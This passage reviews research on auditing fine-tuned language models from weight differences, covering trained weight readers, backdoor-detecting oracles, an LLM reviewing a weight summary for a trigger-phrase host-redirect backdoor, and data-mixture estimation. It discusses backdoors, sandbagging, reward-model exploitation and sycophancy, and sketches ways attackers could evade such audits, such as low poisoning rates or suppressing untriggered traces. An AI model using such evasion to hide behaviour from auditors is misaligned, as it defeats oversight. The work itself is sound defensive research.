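With the adapter, the model that exploits supposed biases in reward models also reported 16 of its 52 trained behaviours, although the adapter had been trained to report only one behaviour per model. But the model never reported the aim behind all 52, which is to get high scores from reward models. Someone auditing its values would still have to infer that aim from the behaviours.

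On behaviours left out of the training, the share of correct answers rose with model size, from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size. The 14-billion-weight model described AuditBench behaviours in 1.9% of answers when trained on one category of behaviour and in 10.0% when trained on five. Adding more categories made no further difference.

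Even a rank-1 adapter worked to some extent, and so did adding one fixed vector to the activations. Changes that small could hardly teach a model to analyse its own weights. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the information was already accessible to the model and that the adapter mostly gets the model to report it. If so, the method detects the weight change only indirectly, through its effect on activations. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the same is true of DIT.

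The adapter can also report behaviours that were already in the base model. Shenoy and colleagues built each of two hidden behaviours into the base model before training the adapter, so neither was part of any weight difference. The adapter still reported them in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when later fine-tuning had introduced them. An auditor who wants to know what fine-tuning changed would therefore have to ask the base model the same questions.

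False alarms are the main weakness. On a model with no implanted behaviour, the adapter tends to report one from its training set. Shenoy and colleagues measured this for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The adapter reported it in 33.0% of answers for two models that do sandbag, and in 15.8% for AuditBench models that do not. If one model in 20 sandbagged, an answer that reported it would be right about 10% of the time:

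$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.330}{0.05 \times 0.330 + 0.95 \times 0.158} \approx 0.10$$

### Weight Oracles

All these methods need the base model or its weight difference. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tried to do without either. They turned each row of a small transformer's weight matrices into a token and fed the tokens to a 3-billion-parameter language model, with questions such as whether the network has dead neurons. They trained on about 4,400 networks with harmless defects and no backdoors.

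They then tested it on 50 clean networks and 50 with backdoors. On the kind of backdoor that passes through the attention matrices, the oracle had an AUC of 0.93 and caught 94% of backdoored networks while flagging 20% of clean ones. On a mixture of four kinds, its AUC was 0.81. The best simple statistic did slightly better than the oracle on the standard kind (0.93 against the oracle's 0.89 in this comparison), but it was no better than guessing on two of the others, where the oracle reached 0.74 and 0.77. Training on general defects seems to have lowered the oracle's best performance but made it more consistent across kinds of backdoor.

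The networks had only about 2,000 weights each, several million times fewer than a typical chat model. Feeding in every row becomes impractical beyond a few million weights. A fine-tuned model's weight difference is easier to compress than its full weights, because a few directions per matrix can hold much of the difference. For large models, this is still a good reason to obtain the base model first and compute the difference.

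### Checking that the answer comes from the weights

An earlier experiment by Kabra and colleagues shows how a model can seem to read weights without doing so. They trained their language model to predict the output of one block of a small network from the block's weights and its input $h$. Accuracy levelled off at 45%. A classifier that used $h$ alone got 45.1%, because the block adds its result to $h$ and its output therefore resembles its input. The language model had learned to ignore the weight matrices. When the researchers split the calculation into single steps and left the rest to ordinary code, accuracy reached 99%.

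LoRAcles have failed in the same way. The first version of ceselder's dynamic-rank model gave answers that did not depend on which adapter's directions it received, and it found none of the behaviours in AuditBench. Changing how the training adapters were scaled fixed this. In *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3 (injection gain α=2)*, a version for the Olmo 3 model, the answers also did not depend on the directions at the usual injection strength, but they did when the developers doubled it. A language model can write fluent descriptions of a fine-tune without using the directions it receives, so this failure may not be visible in the text.

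The standard control compares how well a LoRAcle predicts the correct description when it gets the right directions, random ones, or those of another fine-tune. On 181 fine-tunes left out of the training, the Qwen3-Coder version gave these losses per token, where lower is better:

| Directions in the prompt | Loss |
|---|---|
| From the fine-tune in question | 1.80 |
| Random numbers | 2.49 |
| From another fine-tune | 2.68 |

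With random directions, the LoRAcle can rely only on its prior, meaning its general expectation of what such descriptions contain. The right directions lowered the loss by 0.69, so each token of the correct answer became on average $e^{0.69} \approx 2$ times as likely. Directions from another fine-tune gave a higher loss than random ones because the LoRAcle used them and described the wrong fine-tune. These results are strong evidence that the weights affect the answer, but any particular detail could still be wrong, since getting the topic right may account for most of the improvement.

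Guessing is easier to rule out on the hidden-topic test, because the 100 test topics were all different and adapters with no useful information scored about 1.2. Lucky guesses are more likely on AuditBench, because its 56 models share 14 behaviours. A LoRAcle that ignored the weights and named one behaviour per answer would be right for four of the 56 models, or 7.1%, whichever behaviour it named. Six answers naming different behaviours would include the right one for 43% of the models. The best LoRAcle's answers included the right one for 78.6% of the models, and 56.0% of its individual answers were correct, compared with 7.1% from guessing. To reach 56.0% without reading the weights, it would have to name about eight of the 14 behaviours in every answer. A lenient judge could narrow these gaps, but they seem too large to be luck.

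These results don't show that a LoRAcle can tell good values from bad ones. The shuffled control used models fine-tuned on documents about different subjects, so a LoRAcle could pass it by recognising the subject alone. A harder control would swap the directions between two models trained on the same prompts with opposite answers, or between the insecure-code model and its educational counterpart. If the loss barely changed, that would mean the LoRAcle was detecting the topic and its description of the disposition was a guess.

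These controls also assume that the fine-tuned model's owner is not trying to deceive the auditor. Researchers have shown that auditors of this kind are not robust to such deception.

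## Asking a language model to review a summary of the weight change

The readers in the previous section had to be trained on hundreds or thousands of fine-tuned models. General-purpose language models can already read a text and compare it with instructions, so giving one a text summary of the weight change would take less work. Bulut (2026) tried this in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* A fixed script summarises $\Delta W$ on one page, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra decides from that page whether the fine-tuning did anything it should not have done.

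Bulut imagines a team that uses a small model to write code and receives a fine-tuned version of it from a supplier. The supplier, or someone who tampered with the supplier's data, may have added a backdoor. In the main example, a trigger phrase such as "This is for the Beech trial" makes the model write code that sends requests to the wrong host, such as billing.northwind.invalid when the task names billing.northwind.test. In real use, a change like this could leak data to an attacker.

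To test the method, Bulut made 1,520 fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M, which has 268 million weights. The training data for each version with the main backdoor contained 600 web-request tasks and 300 to 4,800 general coding examples. In 200 of the web-request tasks, the prompt contained the trigger and the answer used the wrong host, so 4% to 22% of the training data was poisoned. Bulut then checked whether each model behaved as intended and counted only those that did, including 47 of the 48 with the main backdoor.

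### How the script turns weights into words

Before a language model writes a token, it multiplies its running vector by an output matrix $E$ that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. The same multiplication works on any vector of the right length, so the script can use it to find which tokens a part of the weight change favours.

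The page has two tables of 40 rows. For the first, the script takes the 16 largest left singular vectors of each $\Delta W$ that writes to the running vector, along with the most-changed columns of the MLP matrices, and lists the tokens that line up best with them. Petrowitsch and colleagues read singular vectors in a similar way, and both methods are limited because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. In three models that Bulut used to design the page, the top 16 vectors also held only 15% to 19% of the squared norm of the MLP changes in the median layer. In 17 backdoored models from the same stage, the top directions showed both the old and new endings of the host name only ten times.

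The second table therefore uses the whole change in one component, the last MLP block. For a token $t$ with input vector $e_t$, the script computes

$$d_t = \text{MLP}_{\text{new}}(e_t) - \text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(e_t), \qquad s_t = E\,d_t$$

and converts the scores $s_t$ to standard deviations from their average over the vocabulary. (It also applies the model's normalisation layers.) No other layer comes between the last MLP and the final scores, so a high positive value means that the update pushes the model towards that token. The script repeats this for the 115 different tokens in the reference answers to six example tasks.

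In one backdoored model, the top entry in the row for the token "test" is "invalid", with a value of 9.0, followed by four variants of the same word, such as "Invalid", at 4.6 to 6.8. Gemma uses the same vectors to read and write tokens, so the vector for "test" can stand in for the model's state just before it writes "test". Every host name in the example tasks ends in "test". The row therefore means that when the model is about to end a host name with "test", fine-tuning pushes it towards "invalid" instead. A reader can work out the redirect from this.

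The page also compares each row with 22 clean fine-tunes that the team makes for this purpose. None of them has "invalid" among its top five tokens at "test", and the value is 9.9 standard deviations above their average. The sign of the backdoor is that "invalid" rises at "test", since a score of 9.9 is not suspicious on its own. When Bulut compared each clean fine-tune with the others, its most unusual row scored between 5.8 and 14.2.

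Unlike a list of left singular vectors, this table shows the sign of the change and which input leads to which output. It cannot show the trigger, because the script runs no text through the model and analyzes one token at a time.

### The brief and the verdict

A redirect can be legitimate. For example, a company that has moved its servers might ask the supplier to make this change. Bulut therefore gives the reviewer a brief, a few sentences on what the update is supposed to do. Under the standard brief, the update should improve code for web requests and change nothing else, in particular not the hosts that requests go to.

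GPT-6 Astra receives the brief, the six example tasks and the page, and has no tools. It can report up to three findings, each with the rows it relied on, and gives the probability that the update has a security-relevant effect the brief doesn't cover. A probability above 50% counts as a flag. For the model with the "test" row, Astra reported that ".invalid" replaces ".test" in the host and gave a probability of 93%. When the brief allowed this redirect, Astra reported the same finding, marked it as covered, and gave 5%.

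| Kind of update | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirect to .invalid, the main backdoor | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to .localhost | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another host | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the host changed | 0 of 12 |
| Two harmful changes proposed by another language model | 2 of 16 |
| Main backdoor in a LoRA adapter | 0 of 48 |
| Clean | 7 of 320 |
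| Harmless hidden rule | 0 of 16 |

The first row shows a detection rate of 85%, and the reviewer described the redirect correctly in all 40 cases. The false positive rate on clean models was 2.2%, with an upper 95% confidence limit of 4.1%.

Bulut removed rows from the 47 pages to check that the verdict depended on the evidence. The reviewer flagged none of the pages after Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, but flagged 41 after he removed the same number of other rows instead. The reviewer also followed the brief, flagging only one of the 47 when the brief allowed the redirect, but 42 when the brief allowed a redirect to a different domain.

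Another control tested whether the reviewer would flag the word .invalid itself. Bulut trained 640 clean models on tasks that openly asked for .invalid hosts, and the reviewer flagged only five of them. This doesn't show whether the reviewer can distinguish an innocent word from a hidden rule, because the word appeared in only two of the 736 pages made from such models. The original model already wrote .invalid when a task asked for it, so it had nothing to learn. The result does support the idea that $\Delta W$ reflects what is new to the model more than what its training data contained.

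### What it misses

Bulut designed the page for the main redirect, and the results for other backdoors suggest that this matters a lot. The method seems to work when a rule replaces one whole token with another at a place the page covers. A backdoor that adds a request has no such place. A token from the added request appeared on 11 of the 15 pages, but in scattered rows, and the reviewer described the change correctly only once. Another model proposed two other kinds of change, disabling an error check and adding a callback address to the URL. Of the models with these changes, 16 passed the behaviour check and only two were detected, which is not encouraging, though the sample is too small for a firm conclusion.

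The review failed on LoRA adapters because Bulut's adapters changed only attention matrices, which left the last MLP unchanged and the second table empty. The first table listed "invalid" on just seven of the 48 pages. Backdoors in adapters do leave traces in the weights, since a trained classifier detected the backdoors from 20 statistics, but this page doesn't show those traces. The review might work better on an adapter that also changed the MLP, though nobody has tried this.

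Less poisoned data also made the main backdoor harder to find. The reviewer caught 15 of 16 models when 22% of the data was poisoned, 14 of 15 at 11%, and 11 of 16 at 4%. Six of the seven pages it missed listed "invalid", but most had only one or two rows of evidence. An attacker with a large, useful dataset could easily poison less than 4% of it, which Bulut didn't test. Bulut also didn't test an attacker who knows about the page. Such an attacker controls the weights from which the script writes the page, and might try to influence the reviewer through them.

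### A short script does nearly as well

Bulut wrote a simple rule that does much of the screening before the language model sees anything. It looks at the rows for tokens in host names and paths, and checks whether each row's top token is a word that never appears in the reference answers. It multiplies the row's score by one plus the number of variants of the same word. The "test" row has a score of 9.9 and four variants, which gives $9.9 \times 5 = 49.5$, high enough to flag.

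This rule also caught 40 of the 47 backdoored models, but it flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones, while GPT-6 Astra flagged seven. Bulut's main comparison used the average of two accuracies, one on models that should be flagged and one on models that should not. The language model scored 92.8% and the rule 88.8%, with a confidence interval of −0.2 to 9.2 percentage points for the difference. A statistical ranker trained on the page's numbers also caught 40 of the 47 when Bulut set its threshold to match the language model's false positive rate.

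The language model transferred to a new setting more easily than the rule did. In a small repeat with Gemma 3 1B, it flagged all nine backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones using the same prompt, while the rule flagged 17 of the clean ones at its old threshold. But an even simpler script that uses only the highest score on the page also made no mistakes on these models. The redirect stood out about twice as much in the larger model, so the page needed little interpretation.

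The results also depend on which language model reviews the summary. Gemini 4 Argon caught 42 of the 47, but an open-weight Qwen model with 27 billion weights caught none.

A structured page also has an advantage over giving a language model the weights and letting it write its own analysis code. Bulut tried the second approach in a pilot on the same Gemma model. The language model picked the backdoored fine-tune in 17 of 17 pairs when it was shown a clean one alongside, but it flagged two of 17 when it judged each model alone. Results on pairs can therefore greatly overstate how well a method will do in practice, where an auditor rarely has a clean version of the suspect model. When judging models alone, the language model often found the changed output but did not call it a backdoor because it could not find the trigger. The instructions for the page remove this obstacle by telling the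 reviewer not to guess the trigger.

### Ten bad models in ten thousand

A false positive rate of 2.2% sounds low, but whether it is low enough depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a public library holds 10,000 fine-tuned models and ten of them contain Bulut's redirect. The expected numbers of correct and false flags are

$$10 \times 0.85 \approx 9, \qquad 9{,}990 \times 0.022 \approx 220$$

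so only about 4% of the flagged models would really have a backdoor. If the true false positive rate were at its upper limit of 4.1%, there would be about 400 false flags.

Reviewing the flagged models again would not help much. Bulut had 31 pages reviewed twice, and each page got the same verdict both times. Five of the seven falsely flagged clean models were also flagged under a second brief, so the errors come mainly from the page rather than from randomness in the reviewer's answer. None of these pages listed "invalid". The reviewer had usually noticed an unrelated word, such as "root" or "list", that seemed to replace part of a path.

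The method is more useful when there is already reason to suspect an update. If one update in ten from a particular supplier were backdoored, about 81% of flags would be correct at the same error rates. A team that receives a few updates a year would also have time to investigate each flag, especially since each includes a specific claim about what changed. All these figures assume the kind of backdoor that the method detects best.

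### Running the model is cheap and finds more

Bulut compared the page with a simple test that runs the base model and the updated model on the six example tasks with their reference answers, which takes twelve passes. At every position, a script records the tokens that the updated model makes at least twice as likely as the base model does, and it keeps those recorded in at least three tasks. GPT-6 Astra then reviews a page of these tokens with the same prompt as before.

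With this output comparison, it flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and one of the 160 clean ones. It also flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters and one of the 48 clean ones. The difference between 46 and 40 on full fine-tunes is not statistically clear ($p = 0.07$), but the difference between 41 and 0 on adapters is large.

Running the model on the example tasks reveals the backdoor even though they contain no trigger, evidently because the update slightly changes the model's probabilities even without the trigger. It makes "invalid" more likely at the end of a host name, but not likely enough for the model to write it, so someone who only read the model's answers would miss the change. An attacker could presumably remove this effect in training by penalising any change in probabilities when the trigger is absent, as Goel and colleagues did in their hidden-topic models. Bulut's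 backdoors were not built to resist either check.

Other methods use the same kind of leak to find out what a model learned. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. For each of the first five token positions, they average the difference in activations at the middle layer:

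$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{average of } h^{\text{ft}}_j - h^{\text{base}}_j$$

They translated this vector into tokens and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate what the model had learned. In a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When they added the vector, the model answered a request for a joke with advice about high-growth stocks.

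Minder and colleagues tested this on 33 model organisms with between 1 and 32 billion weights. An investigator (GPT-5) that was given these results and could put five prompts to both models identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. With 50 prompts but no activation differences, it did so in 39%. The standard for identifying the broad purpose was low, however, since for the models with emergent misalignment it was enough to name the subject or notice the bad advice. The investigator scored at least four out of five, which requires much more detail, for only 30% of the models.

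Diff Mining, the method that Kocher and colleagues used to find planted biases, needs only the scores that the two models give to each possible next token. For a text $x$ and a token $v$, it takes the difference

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

where $\ell$ is the score. At each position it notes the 100 tokens with the largest increases, then counts which tokens appear most often over the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts. On models trained on false facts, it found more relevant tokens than activation differences did, whether or not the training data also contained ordinary text.

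The text used for the comparison affects which words it finds. For the model that exploits supposed biases in reward models, English web text produced words such as "Kotlin" and "chocolate", each tied to a particular bias. Another bias concerns colour words in Spanish answers, and these words appeared only when Kocher and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual text. The weight difference itself does not depend on the choice of text, although Bulut's page covers only the tokens in six example tasks, which reintroduces some of that dependence.

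In its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reports using a related check called logit diff amplification, which exaggerates the differences between two models' scores while one of them writes. This method also requires running the models and does not inspect $\Delta W$ directly.

### Narrow fine-tunes are unusually easy to read

These methods may succeed largely because of the models researchers test them on. Minder and colleagues argue that training on a single subject leaves far stronger traces than ordinary fine-tuning does. If every training example is about cake, a model can lower its loss by staying slightly prepared to produce text about cake, even when its input is about something else.

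They tested this explanation by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along $\bar{\delta}$ with the corresponding part from the base model. This made the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning data. In two of three models it also made the model better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the constant bias were a form of overfitting. (The third model had changed so much that replacing activations along almost any direction was disruptive.)

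The traces of narrow fine-tuning remain readable even when the weight difference also includes all of the model's chat training. The researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with the original model from before any chat training, and the investigator still identified the narrow subject about as accurately as in the earlier comparison. Chat training by itself left few or no readable traces.

Mixing in other data weakens the effect. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added varying amounts of ordinary text. Adding a tenth as much ordinary text reduced the traces considerably, and adding an equal amount lowered the investigator's average score to two out of five or less. Some models, most noticeably Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the reduction.

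This affects how much we can trust the evidence from model organisms, including most of the evidence about weights. These experiments measured activations, but the constant bias must come from the weight change, so a method that reads the weights could benefit from it too. Bulut's detection rate fell as the share of poisoned examples fell, which fits this pattern.

Ordinary text in the training data may also help to explain why rank truncation worked on AuditBench's document-trained models but not on its transcript-trained ones. The documents were all about the hidden behaviour, while half of the transcripts were ordinary conversations, the same one-to-one mixture at which activation differences stopped being useful. This is only one possible explanation, because the two groups also differed in the number of training steps and the kind of text. Researchers could test it by adding ordinary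 text to the documents.

A realistic shift in values would probably be even harder to detect. If a developer's ordinary training made a model slightly more flattering, the cause would be spread among examples about thousands of subjects, so training would not push the model towards any one of them regardless of the input. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training of model organisms, as long as they still learn the intended behaviour.

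### From redirects to values

A redirect replaces one word with another in a fixed place, while flattery can use almost any words, and the right answer to compare it with depends on what the user said. Bulut's page would show flattery only if it happened to make particular tokens more likely where the model was about to write particular others, such as "yes" where it was about to write "no". A page built from ordinary conversations instead of code might show something like this, but nobody has tested one.

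The brief should carry over more easily. A developer could state in it that a fine-tune should make answers shorter and should not affect how readily the model disagrees with users. The reviewer would then judge whether a change in tone was intended, which is more useful than judging whether the model changed at all.

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a frontier model, GPT-6 Astra, could find a change in disposition from the weights. The researchers gave it two fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, one sycophantic and one honest. According to Maier's *Weight-Space Programming* (2026), it failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights. It succeeded on all three pairs after the researchers also let it see attention patterns on texts of its choice. These patterns show how strongly a model connects each token with earlier ones. Guessing between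 two options would get all three pairs right one time in eight, so the success is weak evidence.

In Bulut's pilot, a frontier language model also analysed pairs of fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, and it found the backdoored one every time. A hidden redirect was apparently much easier to recognise in the weights than sycophancy, although different people designed the two tests. The information about sycophancy must be in the weights, since the models in the sycophancy test differ in nothing else. Some trained weight readers have also named dispositions, so the failure shows only that GPT-6 Astra could not interpret this information without such training.

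### Does GPT-6 Astra read weights natively?

Takehi and colleagues made a much broader claim, that frontier models can natively read and write neural network weights. In their best-known example, GPT-6 Astra read the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network, without tools, and answered with 99% confidence that the game was Breakout. In another, it edited 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small chat model, and raised that model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%.

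Honnibal (2026) objected in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that the two examples use different techniques. GPT-6 Astra read raw numbers only in networks with 17,000 to 172,000 weights. In every experiment with a real language model, it wrote Python programs to analyse the weights, and to improve Qwen it could also run the model. The sycophancy test was one of these experiments, and it failed even though Astra could use code to analyse the model's 270 million weights.

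The small networks were also easier to read than they sound. Goedecke (2026) points out in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that their inputs came with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", one for each square of a grid. Three lines of code turn the first layer into a heatmap that shows the player's paddle in Breakout as a row at the bottom. GPT-6 Astra seems able to do something similar without code. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave it an image's raw colour values as a long list of numbers, without the image's dimensions, and it correctly guessed that the image was a jack of spades.

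The Qwen edit was real but more ordinary than the word "natively" suggests. Qwen often repeated itself until it reached its length limit. GPT-6 Astra found a direction in the activations associated with this repetition and changed two layers to counteract it. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) did the same job with a standard optimisation method in a couple of minutes, changing an eighth as many weights.

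In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) ran the most controlled test of the dispute. They trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated patients and planted a relationship in some of the networks, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to describe what each network computes. With the weights in its prompt and no tools, it found the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. On networks with 3,457 weights, it found one kind of relationship in all three runs and the other in one of three.

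This reading was genuine. When Liu and Yang rearranged a network's weights without changing its function, GPT-6 Astra reported the same relationships. They also cite replications by the Alan Turing Institute in which accuracy at identifying games fell to chance after the weights were shuffled.

With a tool for calculations, GPT-6 Astra found the planted relationship in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights, including the 12 runs in which the tool hid the weights and only let it query the network's predictions. Another network was trained on records that left out some deaths among older women farmers. GPT-6 Astra found the affected group in all six runs with the tool, with or without the weights. Liu and Yang conclude that the ability to run calculations mattered and access to the weights did not.

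The instructions also affected whether the model attempted the task. Without tools and with a one-sentence system prompt, GPT-6 Astra declined 17 of 21 requests to audit or repair a network, on the grounds that the problem had no unique answer. After Liu and Yang added a paragraph telling it to make reasonable assumptions and continue, it declined none of 24. A model can therefore fail to find something in the weights because it refuses to commit to an answer, as in Bulut's pilot.

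These networks had at most 20 inputs, so a few thousand queries could cover nearly everything they do. Nobody can query a language model that thoroughly, and both ordinary tests and comparisons of outputs would miss a backdoor that has no effect until it is triggered. Inspecting the weights has the clearest potential advantage for such rare, hidden behaviour. A broad disposition like flattery shows up in many ordinary conversations, so running the model will probably remain the easier way to find it.

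## Estimating the mix of training data from the weights

An auditor who cannot see a model's training data may still want to estimate its mix, such as how much was medical text and how much was computer code. The largest directions of the weight change are a poor guide, since in OLMo a topic's share of the data only loosely matched its number of directions. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the shares more directly, using the base model, the fine-tuned model and some labelled examples from each domain that might have been in the data. It measures how strongly training on each domain's examples would have pushed the base model towards the fine-tuned one.

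### How WARP works

Let $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ be all the weights of the base and fine-tuned models, each written as one vector, and let $\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$ be their difference. The fine-tuning data came from $K$ domains in unknown shares $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ that add up to 1.

1. Make up a training path. Developers rarely publish the checkpoints they saved during training, so WARP places 15 evenly spaced "pseudo-checkpoints" between the two models. In the simplest version they lie on a straight line:

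$$\tilde\theta_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha_t\,\theta_{\text{ft}}, \qquad 0 < \alpha_t < 1$$

2. At each pseudo-checkpoint, compute the gradient $g_i$ of the loss on every labelled example $i$. The negative gradient is the direction in which training on that example would move the weights. Project it on the direction that still separates the pseudo-checkpoint from the fine-tuned model:

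$$m_{i,t} = \frac{\langle -g_i(\tilde\theta_t),\, v_t\rangle}{\lVert v_t\rVert}, \qquad v_t = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \tilde\theta_t$$

3. Rescale the scores at each pseudo-checkpoint so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, then average them within each domain. This gives a table of $K$ rows and 15 columns.

4. Turn the table into shares. The simple readout averages each row to get $\bar m_k$ and applies a softmax with a temperature $c$:

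$$\hat\pi_k = \frac{e^{\bar m_k / c}}{\sum_j e^{\bar m_j / c}}$$

In a model with only two weights and $\tau = (3, 4)$, the direction of change is $(0.6, 0.8)$. An example whose negative gradient is $(1, 1)$ scores 1.4, and one whose negative gradient is $(2, -1)$ scores 0.4, although the second gradient is longer. The first example would have moved the model further in that direction.

The estimated shares depend heavily on the temperature, and the scores alone don't show which temperature is right. If three domains have average scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, a temperature of 1 gives shares of 38%, 34% and 28%, while a temperature of 0.1 gives 71%, 26% and 3.5%.

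The other readout avoids this problem by learning from known cases. The auditor fine-tunes the base model on many datasets with known shares, computes the table for each resulting model, and trains a small neural network to predict the shares from the table. The network takes all 15 columns as input, so it can also use how a domain's score changes along the path.

### Tests with known mixtures

Huang and colleagues tested WARP on BERT and the smallest GPT-2, two early language models with roughly a tenth of a billion weights each. They used four text datasets and treated each class label as a domain:

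- SNLI, pairs of sentences in three classes according to how the second relates to the first;
- AG News, news stories on four topics;
- Yelp, reviews with one to five stars;
- Yahoo, questions on ten topics.

For each dataset, the researchers drew 40 random mixtures and fine-tuned both models on 5,000 examples in each mixture's proportions. They used 2,500 other examples to compute the scores. In each of five rounds, they fitted the trained readout to 32 mixtures and used it to predict the proportions of the other eight.

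The comparison method is membership inference, which tries to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training data. A common clue is unusually low loss, meaning that the model predicts the text unusually well. The version used here flags an example as a member if its loss fell by more than some threshold between the base model and the fine-tuned one. It then converts the fraction of examples flagged in each domain into an estimate of that domain's share of the training data. The error is the average difference between the true and estimated shares, so 0.05 means that estimates are off by five percentage points on average.

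| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random shares | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| Equal shares for every domain | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP, softmax, straight path | 0.086 | 0.130 |
| WARP, softmax, real training path | 0.214 | 0.154 |
| WARP, trained readout, straight path | 0.047 | 0.104 |
| WARP, trained readout, TIES path | 0.046 | 0.109 |
| WARP, trained readout, real training path | 0.074 | 0.121 |

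On average, the best version of WARP made errors about a quarter smaller than membership inference did on both BERT and GPT-2, but the results varied a lot. Membership inference beat every version of WARP in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset: SNLI and Yahoo on BERT, and Yelp and Yahoo on GPT-2. On GPT-2 with Yahoo's ten topics, WARP's best error was 0.063, hardly better than the 0.069 from assuming equal shares.

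The softmax readout is weaker than the paper's text suggests. On BERT it did worse than membership inference. In a further test on GPT-2 and AG News, Huang and colleagues trained the models for longer, and the softmax readout's error rose from 0.175 after 9 epochs to 0.183 after 12 and 0.193 after 18. Assuming equal shares would have given an error of 0.179. The trained readout's error stayed between 0.124 and 0.147, so it seems to work across different lengths of training.

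The paper does not specify what the models learned to predict, so it is also unclear how hard the task was. If they learned to predict the class label, the mixture would directly affect how often they predict each label, and an auditor could learn a lot about the shares by counting the model's predictions. Estimating the shares of subjects in ordinary text would be harder.

### What the score measures

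On a straight path, $v_t$ always points the same way as $\tau$, and only the gradients change from one pseudo-checkpoint to the next. Leaving out the rescaling in step 3, an example's average score then has a simple meaning. Adding up a function's slope along a line gives the total change in the function, so

$$\frac{1}{15}\sum_{t=1}^{15} m_{i,t} \approx \frac{\ell_i(\theta_{\text{base}}) - \ell_i(\theta_{\text{ft}})}{\lVert\tau\rVert}$$

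where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. The right-hand side is the fall in the example's loss divided by the size of the weight change, which is the same for every example. Membership inference starts from the same fall in loss. It takes one run of each model per example, whereas WARP needs 15 gradients per example, or 37,500 for the 2,500 examples.

So the softmax readout and the membership baseline use nearly the same information and differ mainly in how they convert it into shares. The match is inexact because the rescaling changes how much each pseudo-checkpoint counts. The trained readout uses more information, but it also learned from 32 models with known mixtures, which the baseline did not. A fairer comparison would train the same small network on the average fall in loss for each domain. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how much the geometry of the weights contributes.

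The same calculation may help explain the oddest result in the table, that invented paths gave smaller errors than the real one. With the softmax readout, BERT's real checkpoints gave a larger error than random shares did. Huang and colleagues think the real path is noisy because each training step depends on a random batch of examples, while an interpolated path is smooth. But they also tried interpolating along an arc (SLERP), which is just as smooth, and with the trained readout it did worse than the real path, with errors of 0.130 on BERT and 0.172 on GPT-2. The arc's poor result is itself strange, because fine-tuning usually leaves the weights pointing almost the same way as before, and for two nearly parallel vectors the arc and the straight line almost coincide. An implementation detail could be responsible.

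Another possible reason is that on a real path the scores no longer add up to the fall in loss. WARP projects each gradient onto the direction to the final weights, not onto the step that training took next. Near the end of training, the remaining distance is short and its direction may depend mostly on the last few batches. WARP divides by this distance, so these late, noisy directions count as much as the early ones. The trained readout can learn to ignore them, which would explain why the real path worsened its estimates less than the softmax's.

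### Recognising a domain from an unfamiliar dataset

WARP's labelled examples came from the same datasets as the training data. An auditor who suspects that a model learned from medical text usually won't have that text. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) tested whether a classifier can identify the domain of an adapter trained on a dataset absent from the classifier's own training data.

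Rane trained 36 LoRA adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B, two on each of 18 public datasets. The datasets covered medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing. Apart from one early run on more text, every adapter had the same rank and the same amount of training. Rane then computed three sets of features:

- 48 numbers from the weight difference, such as norms, singular values and how the change was spread over the layers;
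- 78 numbers from the model's activations on 200 neutral prompts, such as "Describe your morning routine.";
- 455 numbers from the model's answers to those prompts.

A logistic regression trained on adapters from 17 datasets predicted the domain of the eighteenth. In a separate, easier test, it was trained on one of the two adapters from each dataset and used to identify which dataset the other came from.

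| Features | Domain of an unseen dataset | 95% interval | Which dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 42% | 19% to 64% | 100% |
| Activations | 61% | 42% to 81% | 100% |
| Outputs | 64% | 42% to 86% | 94% |
| Guessing | 20% | | 6% |

The weights were enough to identify the dataset perfectly, but they were much less reliable for identifying the subject (domain) it shared with other datasets. The interval for the weights includes the 20% expected from guessing, so the study doesn't establish that they reveal the domain at all. Rane had expected the weights to do best and the outputs worst. The difference between activations and outputs means little because it is only one adapter out of 36.

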